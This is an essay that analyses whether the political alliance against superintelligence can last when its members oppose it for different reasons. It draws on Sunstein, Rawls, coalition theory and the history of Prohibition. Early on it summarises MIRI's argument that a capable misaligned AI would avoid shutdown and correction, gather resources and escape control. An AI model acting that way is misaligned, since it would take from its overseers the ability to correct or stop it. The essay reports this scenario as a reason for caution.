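# Can AI safety alliances last when members agree on policy for different reasons?

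## Who opposes superintelligence, and for what reasons

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Several AI companies are trying to build it. The campaign to stop them now includes computer scientists who expect such a system to escape human control, as well as evangelical leaders, trade unions and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast. Some safety advocates welcome anyone who wants superintelligence stopped, while others doubt that allies with different reasons will stay when those reasons change.

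### The misalignment argument

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The misalignment argument is that superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape human control, no matter who builds it. The best-known version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The steps below follow MIRI's *The Problem*.

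AI capability does not stop at the human level. Once computers learn to do a task at all, they usually go on to do it far better than people. The program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes requires only connecting ten times as many chips. An AI that can do AI research could also speed up its own improvement.

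MIRI argues that such a system would also behave as if it had goals, whether or not it had desires or feelings. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which responds to every obstacle with a new plan and keeps playing toward a win. Long projects in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, and companies train for it because it is worth money.

Developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goal. They write a learning procedure that produces a network whose inner workings they mostly cannot read. Training rewards outward behaviour, and many different goals are compatible with good behaviour in training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led to good nutrition until people invented junk food.

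A very capable planner with a wrong goal, whatever that goal is, is more likely to reach it if the system keeps running, if nobody rewrites the goal, and if it controls more resources. Its plans will therefore tend to include avoiding shutdown and correction, even without a survival instinct or malice. MIRI (2024) compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on the site of a planned car park. Engineers normally get a new technology right by failing and trying again. With a system strong enough to defeat humanity, they might get no second attempt, and tests on weaker systems are poor evidence of how it would behave.

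MIRI's policy follows fairly directly from its argument. It wants the world to delay superintelligence "as soon as we can for as long as necessary". The argument doesn't depend on the builder's motives, politics or nationality. In a passage quoted in Lawfare's review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn about "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that uses anything like current techniques. By this reasoning, a ban would leave the danger unchanged if it bound only American companies or exempted the most trustworthy one. Breaking up an AI monopoly might make things worse by adding builders. Enforcement that reaches everybody would help. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appeared on the Clearer Thinking podcast, the topics included chip tracking, thresholds for training runs, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China. The policy would still allow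 chess engines and programs that predict protein structures.

Experts disagree about the danger of superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10 percent within twenty years a reasonable figure and has at another time said more than 50 percent. A person could support a prohibition at any of these estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject the idea of an impending superintelligence and expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet.

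A narrower disagreement, over whether a careful developer could get the goals right, matters more for the politics of alliances. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes a wing of the safety movement that sees Anthropic as the cautious company that may prevent disaster, since only a frontier lab can develop and apply the needed techniques. (Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that a major funder of AI safety supports.) On that view, it matters a great deal who builds the system. MIRI holds the strict form of the argument, in which the builder makes no difference, but many people who worry about misalignment do not share that position.

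### The allies' reasons

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched a call to prohibit superintelligence and released comments from signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects these comments. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected to racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters", so Kim may or may not object to a slower effort that had them.

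Catholic concern centres on human dignity. Leo XIV (2026) devoted the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", and Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI, signed the October call. But Catholics can share this concern without supporting prohibition. The theologian Thomas Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, finds measured judgements in the encyclical about the technology's promises as well as its risks, and a Catholic could use the same premise to argue only for rules on employment or chatbots.

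The charge of idolatry is harder to answer. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Geoffrey Miller (2025) called superintelligence "a false god" and mocked developers who speak of summoning a "sand-god" (silicon chips are made from sand). Better engineering would not answer this objection, because a superintelligence that worked perfectly would be a more tempting idol than one that failed.

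The cultural reasons concern family, work and what a human being is. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to outgrow the limits of human nature. Bannon's *War Room* takes the idea seriously enough to have a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, according to *The Intra-MAGA fight over AI* (Wright and Fenster, 2025). Miller's talk described young people who prefer artificial partners to marriage, husbands who are no longer breadwinners, and children who are each "a ward of the state".

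This hostility also extends to the safety advocates, which is awkward for them. Justen traces their movement to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list of the 1990s where a teenage Yudkowsky became prominent. Around 1998, Yudkowsky wanted to reach the technological singularity as fast as possible. When Miller posted the talk on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's circle, the commenter Kaj Sotala objected that it counted "rationalists", the forum's own community, among the enemies of religion. Listeners who believed Miller would discount the people who had worked longest on the problem. Miller replied that moral stigma against anyone building such systems is the main tool available, and that technical safety work often gives cover to the companies.

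Anti-corporate opponents begin with concerns about power and jobs. In September 2026, before a "Pro-Human Assembly" that also featured Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon told Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that "the Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers of acceleration. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to make safety as important as innovation. She cited as an example of progress an agreement in which Microsoft and the teachers' unions set terms for protecting students' data. Such an agreement is a sensible goal for a union, but it can't resolve concerns about misalignment, because no contract with a company changes what happens if the company loses control of its system.

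The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt went further and redefined superintelligence. In the comment that Hardin reproduces, he wrote that when big tech companies talk about "Superintelligence" they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a different kind of system, and whether a chatbot does these things doesn't determine how close it is to that system.

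Sceptics on the right usually have both corporate and cultural worries. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes sceptics who fear for American workers, local communities and children, and who distrust a "tiny and unaccountable elite". Those who propose policies tend to favour limits on minors' access to chatbots and on data centre construction. Both fall far short of an international halt to frontier research.

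National reasons are the least predictable, because the premise that a government should put its own people first can just as well support building superintelligence before a rival does. Miller asked an audience that wanted stronger borders to think about "digital borders" too. He said superintelligent systems "won't be American in any meaningful sense", would multiply faster than any immigrant population and would take everyone's jobs. *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics* makes a similar point, that a fully automated country could flourish "without actually benefiting any of the humans within it". Miller argues against racing to build superintelligence by adding the misalignment argument. He says that the two powers are racing off a cliff and that an American-made system would ruin America as surely as a Chinese one. A nationalist who doubts the misalignment argument could still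 favor building superintelligence first.

Miller holds nearly all of these reasons and puts the chance of doom well above 50 percent. But Miller had found that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, and so spent most of the talk on the industry's best case, in which humanity survives but loses education, work, marriage and religion. Others combine fewer reasons. Moore objected on moral grounds and also warned about machines "nobody knows how to control", while Toscano spoke for the American worker as well as the family. Bannon gave three reasons together when he said the oligarchs had put "the nation and mankind in jeopardy". Someone with several reasons can lose one and still have cause to stay in an alliance, but it is seldom clear from a public statement which reason matters most to the speaker.

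### Two joint documents

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. The one-sentence statement gives no reason for the prohibition, but a context note above it lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and extinction. An earlier statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, named extinction as the danger but asked only that the world treat the risk as a priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement.

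With no reason given, the letter drew a more unusual mix of signatories. They included Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Soon after the launch, the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures.

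Some signers disagree about what the statement asks for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought it was meant to create common knowledge that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, and that it didn't need to request a particular policy yet.

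If researchers ever agreed that they could control a superintelligence, that would meet the first condition and divide the signers. Those who signed because they feared misalignment would have what they wanted. Those who think superintelligence would end work or mock God would have to rely on the second condition, public consent, to keep the prohibition in place.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much longer, with 33 principles under five headings. A coalition drafted it in a series of workshops, ratified it in New Orleans and published it on 4 March. One principle prohibits superintelligence. Nearby principles require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. These rules turn the misalignment argument into engineering requirements. Later principles ban AI monopolies and legal personhood for AI, require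 safety tests for chatbots and labels on AI-generated content, protect "faith communities", and call for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

The Statement requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be done safely, while the Declaration requires only that it *can* be. A successful demonstration in one careful laboratory might meet the Declaration's weaker test without guaranteeing that the next laboratory would be safe. Neither the Declaration's preamble nor its principles mention extinction. The preamble, which the Future of Life Institute says it wrote itself (*Keep The Future Human*, 2026), warns of a "race to replace" people and of danger to jobs, self-government, childhood and faith. MIRI's Bourgon still endorsed the Declaration, as did PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence.

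The Statement gives no reasons, and the Declaration gives many without ranking them, so a reader cannot tell which principles a teachers' union or an evangelical association would give up to keep the others. The organisational signers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore, Kim, Bengio and Russell signed both documents. At least one signer, the Project Liberty Institute, attached a reservation, saying that some provisions on liability and on competition would "need elaboration" before they became policy.

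### A map of six factions

*The AI factions* (Kate Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six camps. The classification comes from one organisation, the Higher Ground Institute, which Gage directs, and she revises it as alliances shift.

| Faction | Position, as Gage describes it |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI means abundance; regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading labs need binding rules now |
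| AI Ethics | Focus on bias and discrimination; influence without election spending |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology |
| MAGA Populists | Worry about Big Tech, child safety and data centres |
| Pragmatists | Shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns |

An earlier edition of Gage's *AI Factions* includes a short glossary in which "safety" means extinction risk to the AI Safety camp, bias to AI Ethics, the protection of children to MAGA Populists, and regulatory capture in disguise to the Tech Right. Justen's scheme has only one left-leaning group, which grew out of research on bias, and no separate camp for AI Populists. Neither scheme has a category for religious leaders, although they are among the most prominent people in the alliance. Kim and the Pope fit badly under MAGA Populists and don't fit any other group.

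The map is most useful for contrasting two camps that want rules for the same companies. Gage writes that every other faction starts by asking what AI is, while AI Populists start by asking who has power. AI Populists could in principle accept a publicly owned superintelligence, but MIRI believes it would be as deadly as one owned by a billionaire, because neither owner would control it.

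## How people can agree on a policy for different reasons

The 2025 Statement asks people to endorse a result but gives no reasons for it. Judges often reach this kind of agreement, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named an "incompletely theorized agreement."

### Agreement without a theory

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, begins with judges, who work with colleagues who disagree with them about liberty, equality and religion. They have many cases to decide and little time, and they must keep working together afterwards. So they agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation of why, and go no further into theory than the case requires. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, adds that if even the explanation causes disagreement, they move to something more particular.

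People can also support the same law for different reasons. One supporter of a law on endangered species thinks that people have duties to nature itself, another worries about ecological stability, and a third hopes that an obscure species will yield a medicine. They don't have to settle their disagreement about nature before supporting the law.

Sunstein thinks this kind of agreement is useful partly because it is quick and partly because it is respectful. A judge who rules narrowly doesn't have to attack anyone's deepest commitments, so the side that loses the case can keep its view of the world. People are also often surer of a conclusion than of any theory behind it. Somebody can know that slavery is wrong without being able to say exactly why. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines relied on past practice instead of working out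 a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said the commissioners couldn't work one out because good arguments pointed in opposite directions.

Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about particular cases. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators set up regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", and officials who took no part in that agreement later decide what the words require. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argues that people writing a constitution depend on such abstract agreements, while people living under one depend on agreements about particular practices.

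The Statement on Superintelligence combines a particular demand, not to build superintelligence, with conditions for lifting the prohibition that are closer to vague terms like "feasible". Those conditions are scientific consensus and strong public support. Somebody would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus and which ones count, and the allies would probably disagree about whom to appoint. The Pro-Human Declaration's requirement of an off-switch is closer to the concrete kind of agreement that interests Sunstein most.

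A court's ruling binds the parties even if a judge later has second thoughts, but a campaign to stop superintelligence has to keep its members for years, through elections and changes of fashion. Sunstein explains how people come to agree, but not how long their agreement will last.

### A truce or a consensus

The philosopher John Rawls was concerned with how long agreements last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he contrasted two kinds of agreement that can look identical to an outsider.

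A modus vivendi resembles a treaty between two hostile states. Prudent negotiators choose terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure both states know this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But each is still ready to pursue its own goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

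In an overlapping consensus, each side thinks the agreement is morally right, for reasons drawn from its own outlook. Rawls imagines three supporters of basic liberties, none of whom regards toleration as a concession. One believes, as a matter of religious doctrine, that faith must be free. Another follows the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill. The last has no such wider theory and finds the political principles convincing in themselves.

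By Rawls's test, an agreement is a consensus rather than a truce if one side would still keep it after growing dominant.

His example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Suppose that the two are evenly matched and accept toleration because the alternative is endless war. If one side then becomes strong enough to win, it ends toleration, because it still believes that heresy should be suppressed and can now act on that belief. The believer in free faith would keep tolerating others after the same rise to power, because that believer's reason for toleration never depended on being too weak to suppress them.

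France came close to testing this when the Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants limited toleration in 1598. According to Dees's *Establishing Toleration*, the two faiths never developed real trust in each other, but each more or less trusted the government of Henri IV. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. By Rawls's standard it failed, but it lasted 87 years, and a truce that long might be enough for a campaign that needs to survive the next few Congresses.

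Rawls was writing about the constitution of a democracy over generations, so his ideas fit a single-issue campaign only loosely, but his test is still useful. One can ask opponents of superintelligence whether they would want it prohibited if their own side controlled the company building it. MIRI would, and so would somebody who shares Geoffrey Miller's religious objection. A nationalist who mainly fears that the wrong country will get there first would not, and neither would safety advocates who put their hopes in Anthropic. The test therefore doesn't separate sincere safety advocates from opportunistic allies, since some religious conservatives pass it more easily than some AI researchers.

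The test also covers only one way of losing an ally. Rawls says that a consensus survives shifts of power so long as its members keep their views. But the reasons for opposing superintelligence include forecasts that machines will escape control or take most jobs, and people revise forecasts. An entirely principled signer could pass the test and still leave after revising a forecast.

Rawls thought an agreement on principles is useless unless people also agree on how to judge evidence, because otherwise they can't tell whether anyone is keeping to the principles. The allies against superintelligence haven't agreed on what would show that such a system is safe, and if a company announced a breakthrough, they would soon have to decide.

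A truce can turn into a consensus. Rawls thinks this happens because most people never work out exactly how their political commitments fit with their religion or philosophy. They can therefore come to value an arrangement because they have seen it work, and if they later notice that it conflicts with their wider beliefs, they may adjust those beliefs. Cooperation also builds trust. Rawls suggests that it is hard to keep believing that people are damned after dealing fairly with them for a long time. He calls this account a conjecture, and the process he describes takes generations, so people who expect superintelligence within a few years can't rely on it.

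### From AI researchers to political movements

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy several years before the current alliance existed. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) addressed a split between researchers who worked on problems already visible, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worried about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could set their dispute aside when nobody was likely to settle it soon and a practical problem needed attention now.

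They gave several examples of policies that both groups could support. Norms against careless publication of research would appeal to people worried about fraud and disinformation, and to people worried about the eventual open release of far more powerful systems. Limits on tools that shape what citizens see and do would appeal to critics of surveillance, and to anyone who fears that one generation might use AI to lock in its values for all later ones. The two groups had already worked together for years on military AI.

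Stix and Maas thought that experts lose influence when they quarrel in public. Nanotechnology researchers did so in the early 2000s, and a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the whole field to a caricature. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems did better. They largely agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 arms control treaty. A few chosen cases can't establish how often unity helps, but the missile case shows that experts who agree on a goal can influence a major treaty.

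Stix and Maas acknowledge that the approach has weaknesses. People who never examine their disagreement don't know where it begins, so the agreement may break down suddenly over a question nobody had considered. An early deal on one policy can also cut off a discussion that would have led both groups to prefer another. Careless drafters may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas call that the worst of both worlds, because it discourages argument without producing a policy. They prefer something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also admit that some people would dispute their assumptions that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying debate is intractable.

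They describe these agreements as a stopgap. Berg (2019) is more hopeful, arguing in *Incomplete Ideal Theory* that people can make progress over time through such agreements, provided they give up on a complete theory of the ideal society.

Political movements are a harder case than researchers. The researchers in *Bridging the Gap* all wanted responsible AI and disagreed mostly about which dangers deserved attention. The opponents of superintelligence disagree about what future humanity should have. Part of the safety movement would welcome a superintelligence that was truly under control, but some of its religious allies would not. Groups with different priorities can take turns pursuing them, but taking turns can't resolve a disagreement about whether a controlled superintelligence should exist at all.

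Movements also differ from experts in that they bring votes to the alliance. Stix and Maas wanted policymakers to see a community of experts with a coherent agenda, and feared that open division would make the researchers look like a collection of interest groups. Trade unions and churches are interest groups in this sense, and safety advocates want them as allies because their members vote. The alliance loses those votes if a movement leaves, whereas someone else can still make a departing expert's argument.

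Those voters care about many things besides AI. Unions care about wages and labour law, and evangelical associations care about abortion and religious liberty, so a party or president can offer either group something valuable in return for silence on AI. Researchers have careers to protect, but few face that kind of trade. They also tend to change their minds one at a time, whereas a movement with a trusted leader can change position in a week.

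This makes the first weakness that Stix and Maas identified, a hidden boundary in the agreement, more serious. Researchers may come across such a boundary by accident, but a political opponent can search for it. A company that wanted to divide the alliance could support strict rules on chatbots for children and see which members lost interest in the other proposals. Vagueness is perhaps less dangerous in politics, at least once the allies try to pass a law, because a bill needs definitions.

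### Words that hide a disagreement

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes alliances whose members don't even agree on the result, because they use the same word for different things. Between 2008 and 2018, Critch held about thirty long conversations, mostly with academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". Working from memory, Critch lists seventeen answers, ranging from the ability to examine one's own thoughts to the sense of balance. Most people seemed surprised to hear what others had said. Nearly all of them thought consciousness was valuable, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection while disagreeing about which beings are conscious.

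Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. It grows because of confusion about a word, since each additional meaning brings in the people who care about it. Clarifying the word could split the alliance into smaller groups, so the alliances that last tend to be those whose members avoid clarifying it, whether on purpose or out of habit. Readers criticised the informal interviews, and one found the method misleading but the concept valuable. The concept doesn't depend on how many people Critch interviewed.

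Supporters of the endangered species law could explain their reasons to one another and go on supporting it, because they can all point to the same text. A conflationary alliance may not survive such a conversation, because its members share a word but mean different things by it. One can tell the two apart by replacing the word with what each member means by it and seeing who would still sign. Critch mentions "alignment" and "safety" as other words that might be conflated in this way, and Kate Gage's glossary of what "safety" means to different factions also suggests this.

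People use the word "superintelligence" fairly consistently. MIRI and the companies mean roughly the same thing by it, and many religious and populist critics seem to as well. Joseph Gordon-Levitt is the clear exception, because he applies it to manipulative chatbots. A law that prohibited superintelligence but left today's chatbots on sale would give Yudkowsky much of what he wants and Gordon-Levitt almost nothing. If many signers understand the word as Gordon-Levitt does, the alliance is smaller than its list of names, but nobody can tell from the signatures whether they do.

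People worried about misalignment and AI Populists mean different things by "control." The first group considers a system under control if it does what its operators intend and lets them switch it off. AI Populists consider it under control if the public can overrule its owners. If a laboratory built a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed its chief executive, it would have solved the misalignment problem but brought about the populists' worst fear. The two camps would then disagree about whether the laboratory had met the Statement's demand for control.

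"Pro-human" is the vaguest of the three. A Catholic may hear human dignity in it, a trade unionist may hear jobs, and Michael Toscano uses it against transhumanism. An executive who hopes that AI will cure cancer could adopt it too. But its vagueness matters less than that of "control", because a regulator might well have to decide whether a developer had a system under control, while nobody has to decide whether something is pro-human. The word is the alliance's name, and many of the Declaration's principles are quite specific.

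### The beliefs that hold a coalition together

Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain policy fights that last a decade or more. Sabatier and Christopher Weible describe it in *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007). The framework analyzes policy areas, such as California water, that have their own specialists in agencies, legislatures, lobbies, universities and the press. A policy area usually contains two to five coalitions. Members of a coalition share certain beliefs and coordinate their actions, even if they only watch one another and adjust what they do.

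The framework sorts beliefs into three levels.

| Level | What it covers | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Human nature, liberty and equality, the role of government; mostly formed in childhood | Human beings are made in God's image |
| Policy core | Whose welfare counts in this policy area, how serious its problems are, what causes them, and the main policy choice | Nobody should build superintelligence |
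| Secondary | Detailed rules, budgets, local problems | Age checks for chatbots |

Deep core beliefs hardly ever change, policy core beliefs change with difficulty, and secondary beliefs respond to evidence. Sabatier and Weible expect people to look for allies who share their policy core, and differences in the deep core don't rule out an alliance. Many conservatives who distrust government in general accept substantial regulation of water pollution because they think markets fail there. By the same reasoning, an evangelical and an atheist programmer could work together for years on AI. Agreement on secondary matters is a much weaker basis for an alliance. Around Lake Tahoe, people who want to develop the land and people who want to preserve it might agree to restrict building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe, but they would still be opponents. Similarly, a senator who supports age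 checks for chatbots is not yet an ally against superintelligence.

Sabatier and Weible suggest that policy core preferences about the main choice in a field, such as whether to allow oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge, "might be the stickiest glue that binds coalitions together". Opposition to superintelligence is a preference of that kind, which is encouraging for the alliance. But their definition also requires that the choice has divided the field for some time, and a broad campaign for prohibition began only in 2025.

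A closer comparison comes from California, where commercial and recreational fishers both opposed marine protected areas off the coast but disagreed about what was causing the problem. They developed different patterns of cooperation and split into two smaller camps on the same side. MIRI blames the way developers build AI, and AI Populists blame the people who own it. If the fishers are a guide, these two groups would continue to oppose superintelligence but run separate campaigns, which is a milder outcome than a break-up. The split would matter most when they had to negotiate the text of a bill together.

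Having opponents also helps hold a coalition together. People remember defeats more vividly than victories and tend to see their opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they really are, a tendency Sabatier calls the devil shift. This makes allies seem worth keeping. An alliance that relies on the devil shift is at risk if some members come to think better of their opponents.

The evidence for the framework is mixed. *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (Zafonte and Sabatier, 2004) analysed 26 years of testimony on car pollution in the United States. The coalitions stayed fairly stable through the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the elections of 1980, either of which might have broken them up. However, the study found little support for the idea that broad beliefs are more stable than secondary ones. Coalitions may last for reasons other than the depth of their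 members' convictions.

Sabatier and Weible also report a study by Daniel Nohrstedt in which political actors gave up some policy core beliefs for the sake of party unity and votes. Other research they report, on offshore oil leasing, found that self-interest mattered more to groups with an economic purpose than to groups with an ideological one. These findings suggest that a religious association or a safety nonprofit would be a steadier ally than a party politician or an industry lobby, even if all of them signed the same declaration.

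AI policy is also a new field. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith built their framework around mature fields whose specialists have known one another for years. In *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues ask whether the same hierarchy of beliefs holds for new issues such as fracking and antimicrobial resistance. People in a new field may still be working out what they think and who their opponents are. The stability of the car pollution coalitions is therefore weak evidence that an alliance formed in the last two years will be stable too.

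### Whether allies' reasons fail together

Rawls and Sabatier both focus on how firmly each ally holds its position. An alliance's strength also depends on whether its members are likely to leave at the same time. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose three blocs of senators, of 25, 20 and 20, support limits on superintelligence. The bloc of 25 never leaves, and each bloc of 20 has an 80% chance of staying. Passing a bill takes 60 votes, so the alliance needs all three blocs. Blocking a hostile bill takes 41, so the bloc of 25 needs only one of the others. The two smaller blocs may decide independently or follow the same leader.

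| Smaller blocs that stay | Votes | Probability if independent | Probability if both follow one leader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 65 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Only one | 45 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Neither | 25 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If the blocs decide independently, the alliance can pass its bill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It can block a hostile bill unless both blocs leave, so it can block with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If both blocs follow one leader, they stay or leave together, and both probabilities are 0.8. The expected number of votes is 57 in either case, so the difference would not show up in a head count.

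A common leader thus helps the alliance pass proposals but makes it harder to block them. The risk of being unable to block one rises from 4 percent to 20 percent. This matters for AI because some important fights, including the Senate's 2025 vote on state AI laws, are about blocking a proposal.

Most real cases fall in between. Let *c* be the correlation between the two blocs' decisions, with 0 for independence and 1 for always moving together. The alliance can then pass a bill with probability 0.64 + 0.16*c* and block one with probability 0.96 − 0.16*c*. These always add up to 1.6, twice the probability that a single bloc stays, so the total rises only if the blocs become more likely to stay. If each stayed with probability 0.9, independent blocs could pass a bill with probability 0.81 and block one with probability 0.99.

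The same arithmetic can help an alliance decide which new allies to look for. If it adds another bloc of 20 that also stays with probability 0.8, it can lose one of its smaller blocs and still pass a bill. If all three smaller blocs decide independently, the chance of being able to pass a bill rises from 0.64 to about 0.90, and the chance of being able to block one rises to 0.99. If the new bloc follows the same leader as the other two, adding it leaves both chances at 0.8.

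Members who give different reasons for supporting a policy can still depend on the same leader or institution. French Catholics and Protestants had opposite reasons for accepting the Edict of Nantes, but both relied on the king's government. An evangelical pastor who objects to idolatry and a broadcaster who objects to oligarchs may both follow the same president. A union that usually supports the other party protects the alliance better if that president changes position, even if the union cares less about superintelligence.

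Different reasons for a policy can also fail together if they rest on the same assumption. People who fear that AI will escape human control and people who fear that it will take everyone's job both expect it to become much more capable, so a long stall in progress would weaken both fears. Proof that developers could control a superintelligence would ease the fear of losing control but probably worsen the fear for jobs, because companies would have a strong reason to put the system to work.

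## What happened to earlier alliances of this kind

Campaigners in the United States have often worked with people who wanted the same law for different reasons. Four of these alliances formed around alcohol, human cloning, human trafficking and prison sentences. Four selected cases cannot tell us how often such alliances succeed. Scholars and journalists wrote about these four because they were large or surprising, and nobody has counted the alliances that collapsed before anyone noticed them. But the cases do show who left and what had changed by then.

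### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" from January 1920. The organisation behind it, the Anti-Saloon League, began in Ohio in 1893 and drew its money from churches and the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. Earlier, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had worked for women's suffrage and other causes as well as prohibition, and the Prohibition Party had run its own candidates. The League instead judged politicians only by how they voted on alcohol. According to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011), it ignored their party and their own drinking, and in Ohio it drove all seventy of the legislators it had targeted from office.

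This let the League gather supporters who agreed on little else. Evangelical churches thought drink was sinful. Reformers who wanted honest city government disliked the political influence of saloon owners, and opponents of monopolies could target the big brewers and distillers. Factory owners wanted sober workers. Labour unions and Black leaders also supported the League.

Some of the support for Prohibition came from hostility to immigrants. In *Group Threat and Policy Change*, Andrews and Seguin (2015) studied the counties and states that banned alcohol between 1890 and 1919. Counties with many native-born whites and rural residents were more likely to go dry, as expected, but so were counties with few immigrants that bordered counties with many. During the First World War, the Anti-Saloon League appealed to this hostility openly, and a publication by one of its allies named Pabst, Schlitz,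 Blatz and Miller as the worst of the country's "German enemies".

The best-known theory of such alliances also uses an example involving alcohol. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle describes laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition for a day. Officials are content because a simple rule is easy to administer. The Baptists and bootleggers never have to meet. The Baptists' campaign gives legislators a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers don't need to explain themselves in public.

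Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had noticed that companies sometimes feared losing costly regulations because the rules protected them from competitors. People on the Tech Right who say that AI regulation entrenches incumbents are in effect accusing the large labs of being bootleggers. Bootleggers support a rule only while it is profitable, and Yandle lists changes that can end their support, including new technology, population shifts, changes in costs, and new information about who really benefits. Bootleggers and Baptists would probably also disagree about enforcement, because bootleggers need people to keep drinking on Sundays.

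The industrialists who backed Prohibition fit this theory only partly. *Reversal of Fortune*, by the economic historian Ranjit Dighe, examines the Rockefellers, who were Baptist teetotallers long before they were rich. Rockefeller's gifts to the League went mostly to New York and Ohio, where the family had large holdings. In 1914, during a violent strike at the family's Colorado mining company, Rockefeller gave $5,000 to the campaign for a dry law in that state, and more later that year. John D. Rockefeller Jr. afterwards called the Colorado gifts "the outgrowth of our large business interests in the state". Dighe still concludes that religion mattered more to the family than profit, which places them mainly among the theory's Baptists, though they shared some of the bootleggers' financial motive.

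*Going Dry* argues that Prohibition would probably have failed without the First World War. During the war, the Anti-Saloon League presented abstinence as patriotism, and people with doubts kept quiet for fear of seeming disloyal, so some of the support was weaker than it looked. The allies had also backed an amendment that banned "intoxicating" liquors without defining the term. The Volstead Act, which enforced the amendment, set the limit at half a percent alcohol, low enough to ban beer. Many people who had supported Prohibition were surprised that the Act was so strict.

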